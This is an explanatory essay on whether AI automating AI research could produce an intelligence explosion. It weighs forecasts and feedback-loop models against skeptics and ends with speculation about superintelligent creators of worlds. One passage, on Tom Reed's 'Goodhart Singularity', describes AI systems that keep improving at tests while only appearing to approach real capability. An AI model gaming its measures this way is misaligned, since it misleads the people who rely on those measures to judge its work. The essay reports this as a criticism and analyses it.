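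The feedback itself may add little. When every input in the model is set to its middle value, progress starts at eight times the recent pace, peaks within three months at a little over nine times, and falls below three times by the end of the first year. That year brings roughly three years of progress, nearly all of it due to the initial jump in the number of researchers. To get ten years of progress into one, the return to research has to stay well above 1 for a long time, and the ceiling has to be far away.

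The ceiling is the weakest part of the estimate, since it rests mostly on informal guesses. In a comment under the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the authors accepts that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulations assume, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The simulations also leave out growth in compute, which would speed things up, and pauses for safety checks or regulation, which would slow them down. The time needed to train new models matters less than one might expect. When Davidson and Houlden let AI use some of its gains to shorten training, their results hardly changed.

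They also sketch what six years of progress would bring, based on estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one. These systems would be superintelligent, but nowhere near all-knowing or all-powerful.

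### Chips and factories

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the physical work of making chips, from mining raw materials to running factories.

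| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with earlier loops included | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | about 75% | about 6 more |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 90% | about 5 more |

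They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have all the data they need about how their own staff do it. Chip designers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, at companies that don't build AI models. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

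The loop that starts last, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as fast. If they also improve the robots' design even slightly, each doubling of their number takes less time than the last. Scarce raw materials could cancel out this gain, though in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

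Physical limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs, cap how far this growth can go. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the three loops together could raise effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by about 32 if the chips could use the Sun's entire output, though they stress that these figures are very rough. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, 23 orders of magnitude would equal 23 years of progress.

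"Limited" therefore applies most clearly to the software loop. Davidson and colleagues find three courses plausible:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip design alone can't sustain acceleration. Growth starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up over time as AI and robots build more factories.
- **Bumpy.** Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Chips and factories start a second, initially slower rise later.
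- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so the later loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

Even the rapid scenario takes months. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's fast takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely, because compute is limited and new models take a long time to train. But they think progress could eventually be about 100 times as fast as it is now, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. As evidence that physical production could keep up, they cite fruit flies, whose populations, including their brains, can double in days. This is weak evidence about chips, however, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

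Davidson and Houlden have since developed the idea with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper as giving a general theory of growth, applied to AI, in which progress in one field contributes to research in others. AI research is then one part of a loop that runs through the whole economy, so a software loop too weak to accelerate alone might still accelerate with help from progress in other fields.

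### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. Davidson and Houlden report that the project's median forecast was eight months from a superhuman programmer to an AI that far surpasses the best human AI researchers, and five more months to superintelligence in every intellectual field. They put the chance of a faster intelligence explosion at roughly 20%.

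The project's current estimate is somewhat slower. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports it as 1.5 years without regulation or deliberate delay. This is the time from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

This forecast is hard to compare directly with Davidson and Houlden's. The Automated Coder doesn't yet do all of AI research, so the 1.5 years include the time needed to automate the rest. In the scenario Gan builds around the estimate, compute also doubles every six months, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold it constant.

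### Many weak researchers or one excellent one

In the research-growth model, research effort is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible. If the model were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Enough copies of a mediocre AI could also do the work of a much better one.

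Tadepalli's alternative model divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. People do the remaining tasks. Because the tasks complement each other, the ones AI can't do hold back the rest.

Efficiency alone therefore isn't enough. Suppose AI could do half of the research tasks at unlimited speed, and all the human researchers moved to the other half. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, total output could at most double. Tadepalli's central assumption is less strict and allows about a sixfold increase, but only greater capability can raise that limit. Capability alone isn't enough either, because when AI learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them. The number of researchers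 doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates and finds that the work done per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives a return of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

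To measure capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in the tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the growth that came from more compute, the return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

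Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, a firmer result that makes it the likelier bottleneck. Efficiency is also harder to estimate. One of the four estimates has it more than tripling every year, while another has it rising by less than 10%.

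The objection is a good one, because Eth and Davidson do convert every gain in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. But Tadepalli's model only partly avoids the problem, because within each task it still treats better work as equivalent to more work. If choosing what to research is one of the tasks, the model still lets enough mediocre choices replace a brilliant one. It also always leaves some tasks to people, whereas the Forethought models begin when AI has taken over all of them, so it is better suited to the period before full automation. Tadepalli's return for efficiency is nonetheless close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, and neither estimate is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

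## The case that self-improvement slows down

The estimates of the return to research are so close to 1 that a modest downward correction would turn acceleration into slowdown. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion think the true figure is lower, or that it will fall soon after the process starts. Most accept that AI can help build better AI, but dispute how fast and how far it will improve.

### Ideas that get harder to find

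Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades only by putting more and more people to work on it. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the four economists found that sustaining the pace takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. They found similar declines in research productivity in other industries. In the American economy as a whole, the growth produced by a given amount of research halves about every 13 years.

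A self-improving AI would also use up its easiest improvements first. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times over the period, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have doubled the number of researchers while making the next doubling only about 15% harder, so the next would have taken a little over half as long. Crowding among the researchers would have weakened this acceleration but not reversed it.

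Human researchers can't multiply that quickly, but AI systems can. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and say that AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's.

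This is a good reply, but it is weaker for software than for chips. The estimated return for AI software is much lower than for hardware, and extra AI researchers need computing power that experiments also need. Machine design might also be more like chess, where each further gain in play takes far more computation than the last. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers one such case, where the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first would then improve only six times as fast as one ten times as intelligent, and growth would be barely more than linear. The writer finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible, though not certain, which is enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

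### Thorstad and the burden of proof

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the claim that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad can grant that people will build human-level AI and that AI will then surpass them, but he denies that Chalmers and Bostrom have adequately supported the further claim of sustained acceleration. Chalmers's argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in design ability, and Bostrom's requires the AI's effort to improve itself to grow faster than the difficulty of improvement.

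Thorstad gives several reasons to expect self-improvement to slow down. Ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, and chips face physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. This last point is less secure because the shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, for example, a linear gain in Elo rating is an exponential gain in the expected odds of beating a fixed opponent.

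He also argues more generally that the burden of proof is on those who predict accelerating growth, since even exponential growth is hard to sustain. For growth to keep accelerating, the exponent r in the growth equation has to stay above 1. Suppose r starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.02 with every doubling. After five doublings, the AI is 32 times as capable, but r has fallen to 1 and growth is no longer accelerating.

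In a famous precedent from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and a little over eight billion people were alive on that day. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to bend the curve of AI self-improvement into an S shape long before it nears infinity.

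But they add that nobody knows at what point progress in AI research will start to slow. Much growth can also follow a slowdown, as it did when world population more than doubled after its growth rate peaked. The prediction that AI will level off near the human level needs evidence too. Thorstad's objection is strongest against the idea that acceleration would carry a machine to something godlike. It has little force against a short burst like Davidson and Houlden's middle case, which hardly depends on sustained acceleration.

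### Hanson and the many small innovations

Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, and they later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a single AI project improving itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because most progress comes from many small innovations by different people and firms. Each depends on parts, tools and knowledge from elsewhere, so a project that tried to improve everything by itself would fall behind one that traded with others.

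To test the idea, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to build tools for improving its own tools until it dominates the economy. Few investors would believe such a plan, yet it has the same structure as the case for a self-improving AI. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory tried something similar in the 1960s, when it built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system partly to make its own researchers more productive. Its inventions changed computing, but the group never gained a large lead over other groups. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. The researchers still did most of it with their own brains, which the tools didn't improve, whereas an AI could improve the part that does the thinking.

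The evidence from AI mostly supports Hanson's account of innovation. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many incremental changes and less through breakthroughs. But small innovations don't have to come from many separate organizations, since one company with a million AIs doing research might find most of them itself. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, treats the small steps as a reason to expect AI research to be automated. He argues that much of this research consists of combining great persistence with ideas from neighboring fields, and that AI already excels at this.

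Hanson's argument allows for fast growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of that size would make the economy double within weeks or months, but the growth would be spread across the whole economy. The same could happen on a smaller scale within the AI industry. If companies learn from one another's discoveries, the self-improvement loop could sustain itself across the industry even if it is too weak to do so inside any one company. An intelligence explosion might then happen without any single machine becoming far more capable than the rest.

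### Chollet and the environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a more fundamental objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a body and an environment. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long on the sea floor. Most human ability also lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve little, and that an AI could become much more capable only if its surroundings developed along with it.

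Chollet added that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. In science, for example, discoveries help researchers make new ones. The number of researchers and their funding have grown exponentially, yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly steady. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, makes a similar point with a parable about a manufacturer. The owner hires engineers, their improvements raise profits, and the profits pay for more engineering. The company grows for years, but such a feedback loop can still peter out.

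Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) addresses only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and doesn't try to prove that an explosion will happen. The obvious difficulty with the argument about environment is that human brains evolved for life on the savanna and have since designed spacecraft. Some minds clearly cope with new environments much better than others. The comparison with science also has a weakness, because scientists' brains have hardly changed since science began. Science shows what happens when knowledge and tools improve while the minds that use them don't, and the case for an explosion is about improving the minds.

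Tom Reed has revived the first objection in a form that fits current AI. He predicts that a data center full of AI researchers, cut off from the world, would produce only a "Goodhart Singularity", named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The systems would keep improving at the tests but would only appear to approach superintelligence. To become good at law or medicine, they would need real-world practice and feedback.

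Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that some measures are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. General methods also spread beyond the task that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. Patel also cites a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, examined AI training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but that the data improved mainly through filtering and artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

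That weakens Reed's argument as it applies to the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It is less relevant to skills that take months of contact with patients, customers or machinery. Patel himself thinks today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. He expects it to become good at AI research first and at most other work later, so Reed's bottleneck could still delay the progress from AI research to other work.

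### Naam's measurements

Ramez Naam, a novelist and futurist who foresaw the fall in solar power prices, has doubted a sudden takeoff for more than a decade. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, responded to two of his essays, including *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. Hertling compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilizations, because both depend on a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

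By September 2026, the debate could draw on data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, that it is superhuman in some narrow fields, and that it will advance faster than nearly any other technology. His main claim is that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. Suppose "strength" works like the multiplication of neutrons in Turing's atomic pile. At a tenth of the required strength, each improvement leads on average to a tenth of another, that tenth leads to a hundredth, and so on. In total, the feedback would add about 11% to the progress that people and money produce from outside the loop. At a fifth, it would add 25%.

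Naam supports this with figures from the companies themselves:

- OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their results on coding tests had suggested.
- OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.
- Anthropic reported that more powerful AI had been key to *maintaining* the current pace of progress.

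If the second figure reflects a constant relationship, doubling the tokens adds only about 7% to the number of experiments. But a count of experiments may leave out much of what the extra tokens did. AI might have helped researchers choose better or larger experiments. Staff with cheap tokens will also spend many of them on things of little value.

The estimate of 5 to 10 is also less independent than it appears, because Naam's figure uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration had already found the loop too weak. More importantly, the calibration describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, so it can't directly show how strong the loop would be without them. Naam replies, correctly, that full automation wouldn't eliminate diminishing returns. But automation could remove the delays from waiting for people. Part of the dispute is also about definitions. Two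 of the model's developers complain in a post for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things.

A month later, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) challenged the best reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find, which is that developers can copy AI researchers at will. In the experiments he compares, more agents working in parallel finish many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. Yudkowsky would partly agree with Naam, since he considered more minds less useful than better ones.

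However, the line between faster and smarter is blurry. In 2026 a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for one agent, so even if a single agent could have solved the problem, nobody would have waited for the answer.

Few published replies answer Naam's arguments point by point. The economist Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, called himself agnostic and pointed out that the case rests on many assumptions. He also expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion, meaning that it will probably far exceed people in most or all abilities. The day after the first essay appeared, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion (Stan,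 2026, *The window for action may close*).

The most damaging evidence is against Naam's claim that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a November report in which METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up since late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check the result. But even the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubt that an explosion is coming, find that progress has accelerated. They argue that each unit of progress has also cost more, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. So Naam was probably wrong about acceleration, but his argument about rising costs has held up better.

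### How skeptical predictions have fared

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated November 30, 2025, El Louadi (2025) claimed that sixty years of research had produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. The paper also claimed that every attempt at self-improvement had leveled off after a cycle or two, that people had come up with every major new design, and that progress was not accelerating. These claims are a useful test case because they are sweeping and a year has passed.

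The claim about acceleration failed almost at once, since METR dates the speed-up at Anthropic to the months in which El Louadi was writing. The evidence for it was already weak. The paper's graph of smooth progress plots performance predicted from the growth in computing power, not measured results. The formula behind the predictions assumes a smooth relationship between the two, so the graph could not have shown a sudden change. A second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so a small gain near the top can be a large improvement. A rise from 90% to 93.6%, for example, would eliminate more than a third of the remaining errors.

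No AI is known to have improved itself through many rounds without people, so the central claim still holds if read strictly. But that reading leaves out most of what has happened since. GovAI reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

Other skeptics made narrower predictions. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*, said there were "no signs" that language models were on a path like that of AlphaGo, the Go program that became far stronger than any human by training in one narrow field. Language models now look much closer to that path in mathematics. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more moderate and considers it reasonable to think that today's models are at the start of self-improvement. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026)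 now takes the "fantasy" of AI automating research more seriously.

| Skeptical claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models won't follow AlphaGo's path (Interconnects) | Failed in mathematics |
| AI won't do a real share of AI research (Kirgis, earlier view) | Failed; Kirgis changed his mind in March |
| AI progress isn't accelerating (El Louadi, Naam) | Probably false |
| Further progress takes ever more resources (Naam) | Stands |
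| No AI improves itself repeatedly without people (El Louadi) | Stands |
| AI won't take off in the blink of an eye (Naam, 2014) | Stands so far |

The skeptics have mostly been wrong about what AI could do, and so have many others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median expert forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. Naam himself notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The skeptics' predictions about the feedback loop have been more accurate, but they have been tested for much less time, because AI has been doing a large share of the research at a leading company for less than a year.

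## The case that the process produces creators of worlds

Thorstad and Naam doubt that self-improvement will take machines very far beyond people. A smaller group of writers expects intelligence to grow well past what even Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's takeoff scenarios require, until it fills the universe or creates new universes. They argue mostly from cosmology and the philosophy of religion, and very little from measurements of AI. They usually use "godlike" to mean able to create worlds.

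### Minds that fill the universe

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the 1930s, and it appeared in 1955, after his death. It describes evolution as rising toward greater complexity and consciousness until all consciousness unites at an "Omega Point". Teilhard associated this point with Christ, and he gave no testable mechanism for the process.

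In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), the physicist Frank Tipler uses "Omega Point" for the last moment of a universe that stops expanding and collapses. In his account, life would by then consist of intelligent computers, which would steer the collapse so that no region lost contact with any other. Light could then circle the shrinking universe infinitely many times before the end. As with Solomonoff's doublings, infinitely many steps would fit into a finite time, so life would have infinitely many experiences. A summary by the physicist David Deutsch, included in *The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013), describes a universe that is finite in space and time but has unlimited memory, computing steps and energy. Tipler expects its computers to resurrect the dead.

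Tipler also thinks this has to happen. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, he starts from the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much entropy (roughly, disorder) a region can hold. If parts of a collapsing universe lose contact, the limit shrinks to zero along with the universe, and the entropy already present exceeds it. So the parts must stay in contact. This is infinitely unlikely to happen by chance, so Tipler concludes that life must be steering the collapse. The weakness in his argument is that he applies the known laws of physics right up to a state of infinite density. The contradiction may only mean that the laws fail before that state.

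The theory also requires the universe to collapse. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse unlikely. Tipler has replied that life could reverse the acceleration by destroying enough matter, but nobody has observed the process he relies on.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil divides history into six epochs. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers until the universe "wakes up". This scenario doesn't require a collapse. Kurzweil expects evolution to move toward the qualities people attribute to God without ever fully reaching them. His sixth epoch would transform the existing universe but wouldn't create another.

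The computer scientist Hugo de Garis calls machines with intelligence far beyond the human level "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In a 2011 essay, *From Cosmism to Deism*, he argued that they might become able to make universes. If so, an earlier artilect may have made ours. This possibility led him to take seriously deism, the belief in a creator who doesn't intervene. The argument depends on whether making a universe is possible.

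### Steinhart's series of gods

Kurzweil and Tipler both rely on supposed laws of progress. Kurzweil's is the law of accelerating returns. Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow proposed that intelligence must arise in the universe and that "once it comes into existence, it will never die out". If the predicted singularity doesn't arrive, skeptics can fairly dismiss such laws. To avoid this, Steinhart suggests treating them as laws that operate across many universes. Observations in our universe could then neither refute them nor give them much support.

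His own argument starts from an old objection to the claim that the universe needs a designer. If a god designed the universe, who designed the god? If the answer is another god, the same question arises again. The resulting chain could have three patterns:

- Each earlier god is more divine than the one it designed.
- All the gods are equally divine.
- Each earlier god is less divine than the one it designed.

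Steinhart holds that only the last pattern avoids "obvious fatal flaws". He doesn't list the flaws, but an obvious one is that positing a designer explains little if every designer needs another behind it that is at least as impressive. If earlier gods are less divine than later ones, the chain can start with a least god, which has minimal benevolence, intelligence and power.

In forward order, this is Steinhart's rising series of gods, in which both the gods and the universes they make improve. To explain the origin of the least god, Steinhart borrows the philosopher John Leslie's idea that something can exist because it is good that it should.

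He calls the result atheistic because no god in the series is supreme, and because the gods are "just big computers", which belong to computer science rather than revealed religion. The problem of evil, the question of why a perfect god permits suffering, no longer arises because each god does the best it can and none is perfect.

The chain need not have a first designer, however. Divinity could halve with every step into the past and never reach a least value, so Steinhart also needs some smallest amount of divinity that a designer can have. The argument depends most on the premise that every god can make a better one. Ord found the same premise hidden in Good's argument, where it has more support because people have at least watched AI help to build better AI. Even if every god can make a better one, the gains could shrink, so that the series rises forever but stays below a fixed level.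 A far greater being could then exist outside the series.

We can't infer from this what people will build. Steinhart suggests that this universe may reach only Kurzweil's fifth epoch, and that the singularity would then happen in a descendant universe. He adds that whether it happens in this universe is not very interesting metaphysically.

### Bostrom's layers of simulators

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) describes how a civilization could create worlds using only computers. Bostrom imagines a "posthuman" civilization that has acquired most of the technology physical laws allow and could run ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of its own past with conscious inhabitants. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations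 a second, so even the higher figure would use only a millionth of its capacity for one second. The program could save computation by omitting details such as the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and by filling in other fine detail only when somebody looks.

He then calculates what share of all people with human-type experiences are simulated:

simulated share = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1)

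Here p is the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, i is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number that each of these runs. Suppose that p and i are both 1% and N is a million. Then p × i × N is 100, and about 99% of people are simulated. Since N could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

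1. Almost no civilizations become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If the third is true, the simulators are in some ways like gods to the people they simulate. They created the visible world, are more intelligent than its inhabitants, and can monitor everything in it and break its physical laws. But they may be simulated too. A simulated computer can run its own simulation, so worlds could be stacked in many layers, with all simulators except those at the bottom subject to more powerful ones below. Bostrom adds that if nobody can be sure of being at the bottom, then everybody, in case their simulators are watching, has a selfish reason to behave well.

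Each added layer of simulation requires more computing power, because the computers at the bottom do the work of every layer above. Bostrom allows that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much. In that case, he says, people living in a simulation should expect it to be shut down when they are about to become posthuman.

The three-way conclusion holds even though people living in a simulation would know nothing about real computers. If people today are simulated, one of the three possibilities is already true, and if they aren't, their physics is the real physics and the calculation stands. The argument depends more on its assumption that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If that is false, simulations contain nobody, and the number of simulations has no bearing on whether people today live in one. Bostrom acknowledges that the assumption is somewhat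 controversial but takes it as given.

Even then, the argument doesn't show that anyone is simulated. Bostrom considers the three possibilities roughly equally likely. Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at 25% or more, according to *If We're Living in a Simulation, The Gods Might Be Crazy* (Blog of the APA, 2024).

Humans are unlikely to become creators of worlds under two of the three possibilities. Under the first, people will almost certainly never be able to simulate their ancestors, and under the second, their descendants almost certainly won't want to or won't be free to. Only the third leaves them much chance of doing so, and then only if whoever runs this world lets it continue that far.

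### Cannon's New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, an American technologist and a Mormon, turns this reasoning into an argument for faith. He and Joseph West first formulated it in 2008. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, gives the current form, which runs as follows in slightly shortened wording:

1. **Courage.** Human civilization probably won't become extinct before evolving into a superhuman civilization.
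2. **Alignment.** Either it probably will become extinct first, or it will probably centralize power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
3. **Decentralization.** As a superhuman civilization, it will probably decentralize power.
4. **Compassion.** So superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are (from 1, 2 and 3).
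5. **Simulation.** Either human civilization probably will become extinct first, or it probably won't create many worlds that emulate its evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
6. **Fecundity.** As a superhuman civilization, it probably will create many such worlds.
7. **Creation.** So a superhuman civilization probably created our world (from 1, 5 and 6).
8. **God.** So both 4 and 7 are true.

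The argument is meant to show that people who trust in humanity's superhuman potential should also trust in something that may qualify as God. Cannon says it doesn't prove that God exists. In *Theological Implications of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2010) explains that he has in mind the God of Mormon tradition, who was once as people are now and became divine by natural means. He thinks the reasoning covers any feasible way of making worlds, including transforming planets, and not only simulation.

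In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, the philosopher Marek Wójtowicz (2025) tests the 2022 version step by step and finds the logic sound if "probably" means a chance above 50%. Without that condition, an event and its opposite could both be "probable", and ruling out two alternatives would no longer establish the third. He also objects that superhumanity can't both come from humanity and have created it. Version 4.0 avoids this problem by referring to "a superhuman civilization", which can be older than ours.

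Another problem is that, even if every premise is correct, the argument doesn't show that the world *probably* has a compassionate creator. If 4 and 7 each have a 60% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%.

The argument depends most on Premise 2, because without it the creator could be cruel or indifferent. Cannon's original reason for the premise was that weapons improve faster than defenses. People now have nuclear missiles and no practical defense against them, so a civilization that survives much longer must have learned restraint. The current, more general reason is that a civilization that spreads power widely depends on cooperation so extensive that it is practically indistinguishable from compassion. Wójtowicz finds the step from destructive power to compassion unconvincing. Compassion toward equals also doesn't imply compassion toward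 created beings. Members of a superhuman civilization would have to get along with others who could harm them, but the inhabitants of a world they made couldn't harm them.

Cannon did address this gap in one of his early versions, proposing that creators would treat their creatures at least as well as they expect their own creators to treat them. This is much like Bostrom's selfish reason for good behavior. It would help only if the creators seriously suspected that they too had a creator, and that this creator would reward kindness.

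Cannon defends premise 1, which is about the human future, partly on practical grounds. Trust in a good future can help to bring it about, just as someone who can't find a chair may still make one. But the argument uses this trust to reach a conclusion about the past, and effort can't change who made the world. The argument also gives no new reason to expect that people will become superhuman creators, since premises 1 and 6 already assume it.

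### Making a universe in a laboratory

Simulated worlds run on a computer in a universe that already exists, but the cosmologist Edward Harrison suggested that intelligent beings might one day make real universes. Air & Space Magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* reports his speculation that another million years of progress might make people smart enough to do it. Scientific American's *Was Our Universe Created in a Laboratory?* raises the possibility that an advanced civilization made our universe.

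The proposal rests on inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded enormously in a brief burst. In *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, Alan Guth, the physicist who introduced the theory, describes how to make a universe from one ingredient, a "false vacuum", which is a state of space that contains a great deal of energy and can't easily lose it. A false vacuum keeps the same density as it expands, whereas ordinary matter thins out. This gives it a huge negative pressure, which makes its gravity push outward. A patch about 10^-24 centimeters across, with a mass of about 10 kilograms, could grow into everything that astronomers can see.

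This doesn't violate the conservation of energy. As the patch grows, the energy in its matter increases, but the energy of its gravitational field is negative and falls by about the same amount. The total stays close to what it was at the start.

The new universe would start as a bubble of false vacuum and expand into new space of its own, without pushing the old universe aside. It would expand even though the pressure is higher outside the bubble than inside, which would lead an outside observer to expect it to shrink. A tunnel called a wormhole would briefly connect the new space to the laboratory. In *A Universe in Your Backyard* (1996), Guth estimates that this connection lasts about 10^-35 seconds. From the laboratory, the new universe would look like a small black hole.

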